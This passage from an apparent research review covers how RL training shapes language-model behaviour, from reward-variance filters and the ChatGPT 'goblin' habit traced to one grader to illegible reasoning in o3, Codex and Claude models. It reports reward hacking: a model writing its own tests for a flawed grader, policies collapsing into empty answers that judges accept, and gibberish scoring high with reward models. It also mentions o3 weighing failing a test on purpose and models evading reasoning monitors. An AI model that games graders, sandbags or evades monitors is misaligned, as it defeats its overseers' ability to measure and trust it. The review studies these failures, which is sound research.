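The size of the gain is uncertain because different parts of the paper report different results for what appears to be the same Sokoban setup. The 3-billion-parameter Qwen model peaked at 12.9%, 15.6% and 17% without the filter, and at 23.6%, 28.9% and 38% with it. A run without the filter that used 128 different prompts with one rollout each also reached 23.6%.

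An agent trained only on the low-variance half of the prompts peaked at 29%, well above the unfiltered run's 17%. This is hard to explain if those prompts mainly contribute harmful updates, because training on them alone should then have been worse than training on all the prompts.

The filter failed on FrozenLake with GRPO, where it lowered success by 3 points in the main comparison and by 5 in another setup. Wang, Gui and colleagues explain that reward variance was similar across the prompts there, so the filter discarded useful ones. They suggest checking how much the prompts' variances differ before using the filter, by dividing the standard deviation of the variances by their mean. This ratio was 0.33 in the failed case and 1.16 and 1.29 in two Sokoban setups where the filter helped, but three cases are too few to establish a threshold.

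Reward variance can also come from luck. Two FrozenLake agents may reason identically and choose the same moves, but get different rewards because one slips into a hole. The filter would favour that prompt even though the difference in reward is unrelated to the reasoning. Wang, Gui and colleagues made the ice more slippery and found that the filter's advantage disappeared when 80% to 100% of moves were random.

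### Tests outside *RAGEN-2*

Results from other teams also support choosing prompts by how much their rollouts vary, but the gains are smaller and less consistent. In *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?*, Singh, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained small models on mathematics problems that they predicted the model would solve about half the time, which is the success rate at which a right-or-wrong reward varies most. With the same number of generated tokens, this selection improved accuracy by 1.7 points for one model and 0.8 for another. Ordinary GRPO with twice the initial learning rate came within half a point of those results.

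Their training had no KL penalty, so the gain can't have come from preventing the penalty from dominating the updates. A simpler explanation is that groups with identical scores waste rollouts. But they measured only accuracy, and single-turn mathematics may not produce the templates seen in agents.

Filtering can also remove penalties that the agent needs, as it did on ALFWorld in *ARLArena*. *EP-GRPO* (2026) describes an alternative, RL-ZVP, which keeps groups with identical scores and builds a training signal from the policy's entropy at each token.

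High reward variance within a group does not guarantee that the model learns something useful. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* trained models on single hard problems and found that a rare success sometimes came from a shortcut. In one case, the model gave the answer to a geometry problem without any reasoning. A group with one such success has enough variance to pass a filter that removes only groups with identical rewards, and GRPO then strongly reinforces the shortcut.

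In *EvoTrainer* (Chen, Shi and colleagues, 2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 designed and revised the training of a coding agent, with people approving the runs. The final recipe also uses this kind of filter, removing groups with identical rewards and suppressing others with little variation. The agent trained with it solved 38.2% of its test tasks, compared with 33.8% for one trained with a recipe designed by people. The two recipes differed in other ways, including their rewards, so the filter's contribution is unclear.

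In *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026), some agents trained with GRPO and added rewards for prediction collapsed into a fixed loop of behaviour with perfect accuracy. Their reward variance stayed high until almost the end of the collapse and reached zero only once they were in the loop. Random noise with the same variance slowed training but never caused a loop, so the collapse also required a reward that the policy could control. Two other rewards had lasting variance and were under the policy's control, but caused no loop. A variance filter would have kept training on the prompts that were leading the agents that collapsed into the loop. Wang, Gui and colleagues acknowledge that a capable model could also learn to inflate its reward variance to get past the filter.

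## Style habits traced to the grader

Starting with GPT-5.1 in November 2025, ChatGPT mentioned goblins, gremlins and other creatures more and more often in its metaphors. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces the habit to one grader, whose reward was meant to encourage a playful personality. The company noticed the habit only when people began to remark on it, because no evaluation score had dropped and no training metric had jumped.

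### The goblin investigation

Users complained that GPT-5.1 was oddly overfamiliar, and OpenAI checked the model for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked for those words to be included in the check. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52%. OpenAI gives no starting rates, so we can't tell from these figures how often a user would have seen either word. The company did not find the increases especially alarming at the time.

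GPT-5.4 brought a larger increase, and a second analysis found that most mentions of "goblin" came from "Nerdy", one of the personalities ChatGPT users could choose. Its system prompt (instructions placed before the conversation) described a playful, wise mentor. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of "goblin", so the word was about 78 times as common per response with Nerdy as without it. OpenAI reasoned that a general internet trend would have spread more evenly. The prompt's request for playful language explains part of the difference, but mentions also seemed to increase from one model to the next, so the company suspected its training.

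OpenAI then used its coding agent, Codex, to compare outputs from RL training that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same task that did not. The reward designed to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out. In 76.2% of the datasets that OpenAI audited, it tended to give higher scores to the outputs with either word.

That figure is a share of datasets and doesn't measure how much higher the scores were. A small difference could have been enough, as the earlier calculation for a phrase worth an extra 0.1 showed. OpenAI doesn't give the number of datasets either, but the smallest number that produces 76.2% is 21, with a positive difference in 16. If the reward had no preference and the datasets were independent, with positive and negative differences equally likely, 16 or more of 21 would be positive only about 1.3% of the time, so even the smallest possible audit would be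 fairly good evidence of a preference.

The Nerdy reward applied only to training with the Nerdy prompt, but OpenAI found that mentions of goblins rose during training by nearly the same proportion with and without the prompt. The company had also reused model outputs as examples for supervised fine-tuning. When it searched GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data, it found many examples with goblins and gremlins, and identified raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as other tics. Reusing outputs this way creates a loop, because a word that RL has made more common appears in more of the fine-tuning examples, and training on those examples makes it more common again.

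In March 2026, OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality, removed the reward that favoured goblins, and filtered creature words out of its training data. GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause, so it still had the habit. It mentioned goblins and gremlins more than GPT-5.4 did, even though it never had a Nerdy personality. For Codex, OpenAI added an instruction to suppress the creatures and published a command for users who wanted them back.

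### What the comparison establishes

Comparing outputs for the same task rules out the possibility that some tasks, such as questions about fantasy games, produce more goblins and also score higher for unrelated reasons. But outputs that mention goblins may also be more playful in other ways, and the reward may have favoured the playfulness. OpenAI could have tested this by replacing only the creature words and scoring the texts again, but it does not report doing so. A later section discusses this kind of test.

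Goblin mentions could have increased whether the grader rewards goblins specifically or playful metaphors in general, because RL also reinforces text that merely accompanies a high score. The distinction matters more for the remedy. If the grader rewards playful metaphors in general, the policy could switch to another creature after goblins are filtered out.

Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, give an exact formula for this kind of spread. Let $s$ be 1 for outputs that contain the word and 0 for the rest, and let $\omega$ be an output's probability after an update divided by its probability before. The word's share changes by

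$$\Delta T = \mathbb{E}[\omega s] - \mathbb{E}[s] = \mathrm{Cov}(\omega, s)$$

where the averages are over outputs of the policy before the update. The second step works because the new probabilities must sum to 1, which makes the average of $\omega$ equal to 1. Biologists know the general form of this formula as the Price equation, which describes how natural selection changes the average of a trait. If 1% of outputs mention goblins and an update makes those outputs 1.2 times as probable, the share rises to 1.2%. After ten such updates it is 6.2%.

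In a simulation with 512 prompts and 16 possible responses to each, Soubki and colleagues rewarded a hidden quality and tracked a trait that had no effect on the reward. The trait became more common when it correlated positively with the quality and less common when it correlated negatively. They also trained a small Qwen model on multiple-choice arithmetic that came with hints from a user, rewarding only correct answers. Their formula for the change in a trait closely matched the measured change in how often wrong hints swayed the model. The formula is an identity and needs the probabilities from the updated model, so it can account for a change that has already happened but doesn't predict which traits the next update will make more common.

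Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) presents Trait Selection Decomposition as a framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common.

### How a habit spreads to other prompts

OpenAI inferred that the habit had spread from Nerdy because mentions rose in parallel with and without the prompt. We would expect this pattern if training raised the word's logit by the same amount in both conditions, since a rare word's rate would then grow by the same factor in each. For example, the rate might rise from 1 in 100 responses to 3 in 100 with Nerdy, and from 1 in 7,800 to 3 in 7,800 without it. But a different reward, or the reused fine-tuning examples, could also have raised both rates together. A control run without the Nerdy reward would test whether the habit spread from Nerdy. OpenAI reports no such run and says only that the evidence "suggests" transfer.

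In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) deliberately created goblin habits with supervised fine-tuning instead of RL. They trained Qwen3-4B and Llama 3.1 8B on responses that included the word "Goblin", using one of 15 system prompts, and then tested each model with other prompts. After training with "You are a helpful assistant", the Llama model used the word in 60% of its responses with that prompt and 51% with others. After training with a prompt called Playful Mentor, a model's rate was 62 percentage points higher with that prompt than with others on average, so the habit was mostly limited to the training prompt.

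A habit tended to spread less when the training prompt moved the model's internal activations further from those under its default prompt. Across four habits, including goblins, the average correlation was 0.72 for Qwen and 0.59 for Llama.

These results complicate OpenAI's account. The Nerdy prompt also described a playful mentor, so we might expect its goblins to stay mostly within that personality. The reuse of outputs in fine-tuning may explain why they didn't. In another experiment, Zhao, Wu and colleagues first taught the goblin habit with the default prompt and then trained it with a different one. The gap between the training prompt and the others shrank from 63.5 points to 4.8. If OpenAI's fine-tuning data had already made goblins part of the default behaviour, the habit later rewarded under Nerdy may have spread more easily. This is speculative, because the experiments used small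 models and direct demonstrations of the habit.

The same paper does show that behaviour learned through RL can spread across prompts. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO on coding problems, using a flawed grader that let the model supply its own tests. The model exploited the flaw in 50% of its responses with the training prompt and in 54% with a prompt that explicitly forbade doing so.

A KL penalty of 0.05 stopped the exploit but also prevented most of the improvement in coding. Accuracy with the training prompt was 38.0% before training, 45.4% after ordinary GRPO and 40.7% with the penalty. Zhao, Wu and colleagues then applied the penalty only to what the model wrote with its default prompt. Accuracy reached 44.2%, and the exploit appeared in at most 0.2% of responses with any of the four prompts they tested. A similar penalty, added to the supervised fine-tuning with "You are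 a helpful assistant", limited the spread of the goblin habit. The Llama model's goblin rate with other prompts fell from 51% to 6%, and the Qwen model's fell from 39% to under 5%. Both models used the word slightly more often with the training prompt.

### Two kinds of blind spot

The Nerdy reward favoured a feature that had no value for the task. A grader can also fail to measure a feature that people care about, such as when it checks the answer without measuring whether the reasoning is readable. The text is then left to change by chance or under some other pressure, rather than being pushed in the same direction in every run, as it is when the grader rewards a feature.

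In *Why is AI-generated language so hard to understand?*, Clark, Martin and Mahowald (2026) produced both effects in an experiment. They used GRPO to train a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model to turn structured records of events into English sentences. The model could phrase each event in two correct ways, and one was usually shorter, for example because it left out an optional "that". Only some runs penalized length.

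Without a length penalty or a KL penalty, the runs ended up using the shorter phrasing anywhere from 0% to 100% of the time, depending on the random seed. With even the smallest length penalty, every seed settled on the shorter phrasing. People choose between the two forms by context, so a model that always picks either one has moved away from human usage.

The scattered results fit the earlier theory of KL penalties, since without a penalty nothing returns equally rewarded phrasings to their original proportions after they drift by chance. When Clark and colleagues added a KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.04, the preference for short phrasings still grew with the length penalty, but more gradually. A KL penalty can therefore keep a feature stable if it doesn't affect the grade, but only slows the growth of a feature that the grader rewards.

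The models also left out optional "that" in constructions that had not been part of training. Of four unrelated constructions with a shorter and a longer form, only one shifted, and only without the KL penalty.

### Meaningless text with high scores

A policy can abandon its task if the grader rewards an irrelevant feature strongly enough. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes an RLVR run in which another language model, Qwen2.5-72B, judged whether each response agreed with a reference answer. The policy collapsed into responses of fewer than 30 tokens that announced a solution but gave none, and the judge kept accepting them. The KL divergence rose sharply during the collapse.

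The researchers then gave ten empty responses of this kind, including single punctuation marks, to a range of judges. These are the average shares that the judges accepted as correct on a benchmark of questions from many subjects:

| Judge | Empty responses accepted |
|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 66.2% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 51.4% |
| Omni-Judge, trained to check answers | 19.6% |
| GPT-4o | 10.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 9.0% |
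| OpenAI's o1 | 0.9% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 0.7% |
| Two judges retrained by the researchers | 0.0% and 0.1% |

Even if judges rarely accept empty responses, training can go wrong, because a policy that finds one that works reliably can repeat it for every question. The acceptance rate for a single response therefore matters more than the average, and GPT-4o accepted one empty response 28.9% of the time. Larger judges were often more likely than smaller ones to accept such responses. Asking a judge to reason first or taking a majority vote did not reliably help, but removing the question from the judge's prompt did.

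To retrain the judges, Zhao, Liu and colleagues took 20,000 model-written solutions, kept only the first sentence of each and labelled these openings wrong. They added them to 160,000 ordinary examples. The smaller retrained judge still agreed closely with people about ordinary answers, so it had not simply learned to reject more. The retrained judges also resisted empty responses that were similar to, but not in, their training data. These results suggest that developers can correct a known weakness in a judge with little effort.

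Reward models that output a score have related problems. In *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*, Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026) used RL to search for unreadable text with high scores. Their main target was a Skywork reward model that ranked first on a public benchmark. It gave reference answers from GPT-5 an average of 17.5, while the best set of gibberish averaged 43.8. The model overrated particular patterns that the search had found, not nonsense in general, since random tokens averaged −3.4.

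Ordinary training might not find those patterns. Zhang, Huo and colleagues scrambled the policy's tokens before scoring them, so their search began with gibberish, whereas a normal policy begins with readable text and would have to move a long way to reach them. They also used no KL penalty. By the formula from the theory section, a policy that always wrote one fixed string of 2,000 tokens, each with a 1-in-22,000 chance under the reference model, would incur a penalty of about 1,000 points at $\beta = 0.05$. At $\beta = 0.001$ the penalty would be only 20 points, less than the 26 points gained over GPT-5's answers. Kwa and colleagues found little to exploit when they searched an older reward model for overrated strings, but this result makes their finding less reassuring for runs with a weak penalty.

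### Reasoning that weaker models can't use

The main evidence for the second kind of blind spot concerns readability. Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026), in *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, collected 84,396 chains of thought from 12 open models on competition mathematics, graduate-level science and law-school logic puzzles. They cut correct chains of thought at many points and had two small models, with 1 and 3.8 billion parameters, continue from there. A chain of thought scored well if the small models could reach the right answer from its early parts as well as its later ones. This test measures how much the reasoning helps another model solve the problem, whereas Sullivan and Koller's test had readers guess the original model's answer.

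The paper concludes that the highest-performing models are among the least legible. Its results for individual models are more mixed:

| Model | Accuracy | Rank for helping small models |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 81% | 11th |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 76% | 9th |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 70% | 1st |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 70% | 3rd |
| OpenReasoning-32B | 58% | 2nd |
| Gemma 3 12B | 49% | 7th |

Roytburg and colleagues report a correlation of −0.39 between accuracy and legibility. Ranking the 12 models by their overall results gives only about −0.17, which is too weak to distinguish from zero with so few models. The two GPT-OSS models account for much of the pattern. Length seems to matter more than accuracy, since longer chains of thought tended to help the small models more (a correlation of 0.68). A concise model may skip steps that a weaker reader needs.

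Legibility also helped with monitoring, at least in mathematics. When small models had to flag wrong solutions, their flags were more often right for solutions from models whose reasoning ranked high on legibility. On the science questions, this relationship disappeared once the researchers accounted for length. They suggest that the small models lacked the facts needed to check the reasoning.

To test whether reward models would encourage legible reasoning, Roytburg and colleagues used three, including the Skywork model that gibberish could fool, to score the chains of thought. On problems that all 12 reasoning models had solved, the scores had almost no relationship with legibility. The weak relationship in the full data apparently reflected accuracy alone. These reward models would therefore neither cause reasoning to become less legible nor prevent it. The study compares finished models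 that differ in many ways, so it can't show that RL made any of them less legible. It also didn't test legibility with human readers.

### Why AI prose is hard to read

The study by Clark and colleagues began with the finished prose of recent models, which many readers find difficult. They looked for features that earlier research had linked to slower or harder reading:

| Feature | Example |
|---|---|
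| A noun used as a verb | "calendar it" |
| A thing as the subject of a verb that suits people or animals | "The whole conversation is eating its own tail" |
| Three or more nouns in a row | "reader-patience budget" |
| A relative clause without "that" | "the job you hate" |
| Long gaps between related words | a subject separated from its verb by a long phrase |
| Rare word combinations | pairs that never occur in a large sample of other text |

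They collected 120 casual conversations, 45 coding sessions and 980 essays from 14 models, nine at or near the frontier and five small open ones. They compared the conversations with film subtitles, the coding sessions with posts from the question-and-answer site StackExchange, and the essays with 2,934 highly rated student essays.

All nine of the stronger models used verbs such as "eat" with inanimate subjects more often than people did. In the essays, the only texts that allowed the comparison, they also used rare word combinations more often than people. In conversation, most of them left longer gaps between related words and used more stacked nouns and more relative clauses without "that". The human text for conversation came from subtitles, which only roughly match a conversation with a chatbot, so some of the differences may come from the kind of text.

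In a second comparison, Clark and colleagues translated each sentence into Japanese and back, which keeps most of the meaning but changes the wording. Most of the difficult features became less common, which suggests that the models had used them where plainer wording was available. Translation software tends to replace unusual wording in any text, so some decline was likely anyway. But the features' frequency changed little in text from the small Llama models and the Olmo base model, so this tendency probably doesn't explain the whole effect.

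Differences between models suggest that the effects come from training after pretraining. In the Olmo family, they grew from the base model to the chat model and again to the reasoning model, which resembled the frontier models. Developers can evidently make a newer model easier to read, since Claude Opus 5.5 scored lower than its predecessor, Opus 5, in 19 of 21 comparisons of features that make text difficult, and in eight of them the difference was larger than the margins of error.

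Clark and colleagues propose that training on mathematics, code and reasoning favours dense text because the reward depends on correct results and space in the context is limited. Their length-penalty experiment shows that such pressure can change a model's grammar, but it tested only pairs of phrasings in short sentences. The researchers could not observe how the frontier models were trained, so the experiment doesn't establish that the same thing happened to them. The longer chains of thought that helped small models in the legibility study are consistent with the idea, but neither study measured how quickly or accurately people understood the text.

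### A model that grades itself

In *Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas* (Zhong, 2026), a small model, Qwen3.5-2B, graded its own answers, so the grader changed along with the policy, unlike in the earlier cases. The model answered questions about AI, moral dilemmas and itself, and after each answer it chose a reward from 0 to 9 with no criteria to follow. GRPO used that number as the answer's reward. The rating reply was rewarded only for giving a valid number, so training did not directly encourage higher ratings.

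Zhong did 60 runs of 600 training steps each. In half of them, Zhong asked the model to grade its response, and in the other half told it that it was in training and could use the reward to shape itself. Every run used the same starting model and the same prompts in the same order, but the results all differed somewhat. Some models wrote about bliss or loving the universe, and one described itself as the Guardian Angel of China. Others produced hyphenated word salad, or praised their own answers as complete and worthy of full marks.

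The untrained model always denied having feelings, while many of the trained models claimed to have them. Many also answered "yes" to almost any question, so those claims are weak evidence of what the models represent internally. Zhong calls the work a toy project and did not test most of the design choices separately.

Runs probably develop different styles because the policy and the grader share weights. An update that makes a style more common can also change how the model rates that style, so a small chance preference may grow in one run and vanish in another. The earlier suggestion that habits caused by a biased grader should recur across random seeds holds for a fixed grader, but when the grader changes along with the policy, its preferences can cause drift toward a different style in each run.

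## Odd language in the reasoning of deployed models

Most of the models in the earlier experiments were small enough for researchers to retrain with one setting changed. Outsiders can't do that with the models that AI companies sell, so they depend on the excerpts and statistics that companies and their testers publish. OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model from April 2025, is the best-documented case. Its chains of thought repeatedly use a handful of words, including "disclaim", "illusions", "overshadow", "vantage" and "parted", in places where they make little sense.

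Schoen and colleagues, who tested o3 for deceptive behaviour, found such words by comparing word frequencies in its reasoning with those in web text from 2017. "Overshadow" was up to 60,000 times as common in the reasoning. The odd words were more common when o3 answered GPQA, a benchmark of graduate-level science questions, than in the deception tests, so the tests' unusual scenarios don't explain the words.

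Some of these words seem to add no meaning. In the online discussion of *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026), a study by Schoen and Nitishinskaya, one of the researchers quotes a passage in which o3 considers failing a test on purpose. One line reads "But overshadow parted illusions: The typical model (ChatGPT) is high performance". The argument still makes sense without "overshadow parted illusions", which appears roughly where a person might write "there's a problem". The passage also uses "cunning" oddly, as a noun that often refers to a model that would fail deliberately, but the reasoning would not make sense without that word.

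### Ordinary words with new meanings

Schoen and Nitishinskaya studied copies of o3 that OpenAI, which published the study, had saved during capability training, the RL stage that taught the model to solve tasks before any safety training. They tracked how o3 used the words "reward", "watchers", "scoreboard" and "aggregator" in five test scenarios. It rarely used them early in this stage but used them more later, when a larger share of the uses referred to something outside the scenario that might be checking or scoring the model. In a story about a treatment plant, for instance, "watchers" could mean the plant's inspectors or the model's own graders.

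Lazaridou and colleagues saw the same kind of semantic drift in the speaker that wrote "tree" to refer to the ground. A word count can miss this drift. For example, if o3 wrote "scoreboard" ten times in each of two sets of transcripts, but meant its own score twice in the first set and eight times in the second, the counts would be identical. OpenAI reports that finding these terms took extensive manual review, whereas "disclaim" and "illusions" were easier to spot.

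The results may overstate how much the meanings changed. A model that reasons more often about its graders will use words for graders more often, even if the words' meanings haven't changed, and "watchers" is a natural word for graders. "Aggregator" is stronger evidence of a changed meaning, because few people would call a grader that. All five scenarios test for deception or similar misbehaviour, so they don't show what happened to o3's vocabulary in ordinary work.

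The name "Redwood" also seems to have acquired a broader meaning. Redwood Research is an AI safety organisation, and in the five scenarios o3 wrote "Redwood" more often than "OpenAI", generally in connection with deception, evaluation or alignment. METR noticed the same usage in GPT-5, which seemed to apply the name to almost anything related to AI safety or testing. A reader could easily conclude that the model believed Redwood had written the test, when the name may only have meant that this looked like a test.

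### Non-English words in Codex's reasoning

For a later coding model, the clearest change was in its mixture of languages. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex* (2026) is a system card, the safety report that a developer publishes with a model. It includes measurements by Apollo Research, which tested a nearly finished version:

| Model | Reasoning tokens in non-Latin script | Per 10,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
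| GPT-5 | 0.016% | 1.6 |
| GPT-5.2 Robin Alpha | 0.012% | 1.2 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 0.55% | 55 |

The rate for Codex is about 34 times that of GPT-5. Apollo found that the foreign words often made sense as substitutes for English ones, but were also more frequent when the reasoning had degraded into repetitive loops. The average may therefore combine sensible substitutions with words produced in loops. If loops made up 5% of the tokens, and 11% of the tokens in them were non-Latin, they would account for the entire 0.55%. OpenAI gives no separate figure for the loops.

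A language-consistency reward like DeepSeek's would barely discourage mixing at this level. If we treat tokens as words, a chain of thought with 0.55% foreign words would earn 0.9945 instead of 1. If a foreign word helped even slightly with the answer, using it would raise the policy's total reward.

### Dense notation in Claude's reasoning

Anthropic's Claude models had a reputation for readable reasoning. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, two versions of one underlying model, reports that their thinking text was denser than in earlier models, with more jargon and clipped sentences. A few passages were almost completely illegible. Anthropic ran about 2,900 sessions in which either a version of Opus 4.8 or Mythos 5 itself probed Mythos 5, and a judge model scored the transcripts. Mythos 5 scored clearly higher for illegible thinking than the earlier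 models Mythos Preview, Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 4.6.

Anthropic also used Claude models to summarise several hundred thousand transcripts from across Mythos 5's training. Illegible reasoning appeared in a few RL environments during long rollouts. The worst environment was a card puzzle. Near the end of training, most episodes with long reasoning began in ordinary language and gradually became incomprehensible. Anthropic prints an extreme excerpt of long hyphenated chains with card symbols, arrows, skull emojis and the German curse "verdammt".

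Parts of the excerpt are still decipherable. "K♣→t2" seems to mean moving the king of clubs to a column called t2, and the cards in braces seem to be the ones filling the puzzle's few spare spaces. The skulls tend to appear where the plan fails. The excerpt looks more like private working notes than o3's filler, though only an experiment could show whether the model needs this text.

Mythos 5 typically returned to a more normal style shortly before calling a tool or answering a person. We would expect this if the reward depended on the calls and answers and nothing scored the text in between. Training evidently hadn't removed the model's ability to write normal English.

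In another transcript, Mythos 5 used the Chinese word for "prove" in the middle of an English phrase. Apollo saw the same kind of coherent substitution in Codex. Apollo's measure would detect the Chinese word but not "verdammt", which is in Latin script.

Although Mythos 5's reasoning was harder to read, the model was generally worse than Mythos Preview at hiding its intentions in tests where a monitor read that reasoning. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra could evade such monitors in adversarial tests but showed no sign of hiding reasoning inside ordinary text, which is a different problem from odd vocabulary.

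The change in Mythos 5, Anthropic's largest model, also appeared in the smaller Claude Sonnet 5. *Claude Sonnet 5 is not frontier but has its uses* quotes Anthropic's finding that illegible thinking was "up somewhat from earlier models", usually as dense or repetitive text with occasional words in the wrong language.

### Is drift the default?

Researchers disagree about how typical o3 is. Some think that outcome-based RL shifts word meanings by default, and that models with readable reasoning write that way because their developers trained them to, deliberately or by accident. Others think that o3 is an outlier produced by its starting point and training set-up, and that a model which begins RL with readable reasoning can keep it. The two sides disagree about how words shift and how readable the text stays, but neither thinks that o3 invented a whole new language.

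The best evidence for drift by default is the series of o3 checkpoints, which shows "watchers" and "aggregator" changing during RL, before any safety training. Other developers have reported related problems. DeepSeek found that R1-Zero mixed languages, and Meta found that its coding model learned to produce gibberish. Anthropic has said that it directly rewarded the chain of thought in models before Claude 4.5, and that later models still learned from reasoning written by earlier ones. This is a plausible reason why Claude's reasoning stayed readable for so long.

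Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* (2026) reports that some later Claude models (Mythos Preview, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6) also had their chains of thought accidentally exposed to graders, in 8% of RL episodes. Readable reasoning in those models is therefore poor evidence that RL leaves language unchanged.

The strongest argument against the idea that hard problems force models into strange language is that many capable models don't write like o3. People who have read a lot of reasoning from Gemini, Grok, Qwen, DeepSeek and Kimi models describe it as much closer to ordinary English, although several of these models outperform o3. If the idea were right, the more capable models should write more strangely. On one chemistry question, DeepSeek-R1 worked through the naming of a ring compound in plain sentences, while o3 kept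 inserting "vantage illusions parted". That comparison is not entirely fair, because R1 was trained with a language reward. But R1-Zero had no such reward, and readers who know both R1-Zero and o3 say R1-Zero was also easier to follow.

Shorthand can also come from human writing. During long logic puzzles, DeepSeek-V3.2 drops verbs and spaces and shortens the names in the puzzle. It turns "Dog" into "Dg", which takes two tokens instead of one. This suggests that the model is imitating a person's hurried notes rather than inventing an efficient code. Some models' stray Chinese also contains an error people make when typing on a phonetic keyboard, which is to replace one character with another that sounds the same.

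Both positions are hard to refute. If every unreadable model counts as evidence for drift by default, and every readable one as evidence of hidden training towards readability, no observation of a finished model could count against drift by default. Its supporters similarly complain that defenders of the outlier view can always blame a flaw in training when another model develops odd language, but didn't predict which model would be next.

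The two sides are also partly arguing about different amounts of drift. The checkpoints support the modest claim that the use of some words changed during outcome-based RL. They don't show that reasoning usually becomes unreadable, and the models with readable reasoning are good evidence that it often doesn't, at least with the training those models received.

The illegible reasoning in Mythos 5 weakens the idea that strange reasoning is mainly an OpenAI problem. It appeared in only a few of the model's training environments. All of the environments trained the same model from the same starting point, so neither outcome rewards nor the starting point alone can explain the difference between them. The length of the rollouts and the type of task must matter too. A card puzzle, for example, is full of short symbols and repeated states, which makes private notation both easy to develop and useful.

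### Repetition that came after capability training

The best-known samples of o3's reasoning repeat the same words over and over. When a user asked o3 to interpret a phrase made of eight odd words it often uses, it tried initials, synonyms and ciphers, then wrote one 14-word phrase 14 times before breaking out of the loop. It never noted that it was producing the words it was trying to explain. This suggests that the repetition carried little meaning, although a model might be able to use text in its own reasoning that it can't interpret when a user supplies it.

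One of the researchers who studied o3 has since reported that loops like "disclaim disclaim illusions" were far less common at the end of capability training than in the finished model. The researcher believes that most of the increase came from supervised fine-tuning applied directly to the chain of thought during the safety training that followed. The report gives no rates, and only a few transcripts from the earlier version are public, so outsiders can't check the size of the effect.

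The odd individual words appeared before the loops did. OpenAI quotes a line from before safety training with "(makes illusions)" inserted partway through, and the passage about failing a test on purpose appears to come from the same stage.

If the report is right, the loops are no longer good evidence of what outcome rewards do to language. People who think language drifts by default can still cite the words whose meanings shifted, since that evidence doesn't depend on the loops. However, they attribute readable reasoning to pressure from developers, and here such pressure seems to have made the reasoning worse. They can reasonably reply that fine-tuning on safety examples is very different from rewarding clear prose. If so, knowing that a developer trained on the chain of thought doesn't tell us whether the text became easier or harder to read.

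Supporters of the outlier view see the report as a striking example of odd text caused by one company's choice of training stages. They add that o3 was already stranger than other models before those loops appeared. Without the loops, though, the vocabulary is harder to dismiss as useless filler, because more of what remains resembles "cunning" or "watchers", words that have a place in the argument.

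The four explanations in the earlier sections (weak KL penalties, entropy, blind spots in the grader and coarse credit) all concern RL. If supervised fine-tuning produced most of o3's loops, a fault in the RL reward can't be their whole cause. The fine-tuning may have amplified words that RL had already made common, but nobody has published a comparison that would show this.

### Training that outsiders can't see

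To interpret a finished model's language, we would need to know what kinds of training affected its reasoning, and even developers don't always know. OpenAI did not discover that some graders had access to the chain of thought until it built a system to search past training runs for the problem. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, the affected grader scored about 1.5% of trajectories. Redwood Research suggests that the run might have involved ten trillion tokens. At that size, 1.5% would be 150 billion tokens, but the real amount is a commercial secret.

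Redwood mostly agrees with OpenAI that this accident probably did little damage to monitoring. It considers two other influences more likely to matter, one of which is *spillover*, where rewarding a model's answers also changes the style of its reasoning. A company could keep every grader from seeing the chain of thought and still make it more readable by rewarding clear answers. This makes it hard to find a deployed model that received no pressure towards readability, which is the case the two sides most need.

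Transcript excerpts are also selected, so they can show that a fault occurred but not how often. In a review of 300,000 transcripts, a fault that affected one in 10,000 would still produce 30 examples, enough to fill several pages of a report. Statistics such as Apollo's token counts and the comparison with web text are much better evidence of frequency. So is Anthropic's statement that most long episodes of the card puzzle became incomprehensible, even though the printed excerpt is extreme.

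Excerpts are also easy to overinterpret. In the discussion of *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, the researcher warns that o3's reasoning often fits several incompatible explanations of why it acted as it did, and compares turning it into one clear narrative to reading tea leaves. Odd vocabulary is similarly ambiguous. In some sentences, "overshadow" seems to mean "however" but can also be deleted as filler, so readers who already believe it is a code word or filler can find support for either view.

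Redwood is also concerned about data inherited from earlier models. OpenAI sometimes fine-tunes a new model on an older one's outputs, and reused outputs also helped spread the goblins. GPT-5 may therefore have picked up "illusions" and "Redwood" from o3, in which case the two models provide only one piece of evidence about RL. Redwood doesn't establish that this happened with these words. OpenAI could find out by counting them in GPT-5's reasoning just before its RL began. If they were already common, GPT-5 inherited them, but if they were rare and became common during RL, then RL produced the same odd vocabulary a second time.

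## Detecting drift and telling it apart from deliberate gaming

People noticed ChatGPT's goblins by reading its answers, but developers can't find most drift that way. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes an open-weight model that generated more than 100 million rollouts in four weeks of training. A person reading one a minute, day and night, would need about 190 years to read them all. Developers therefore need automatic measures to notice a change and separate tests to find its cause.

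### What each measure catches

| Measure | What it catches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Reward | Failures that the grader checks for | Odd text that the grader ignores or favours |
| KL divergence from the reference model | Text the reference model would hardly ever write, such as word salad | Growth of a habit the reference model already had; a few extreme tokens hidden in an average |
| Entropy | Convergence on a few phrases; sudden eruptions | Varied reasoning that ignores the task |
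| Repetition rate | Loops and duplicated sentences | Nonsense whose words keep changing |
| Share of each script or language | Chinese words in English reasoning | Meaningless English; for script counts, foreign words in the same alphabet |
| Format errors | Missing tags and calls that no program can run | Valid calls that serve no purpose |
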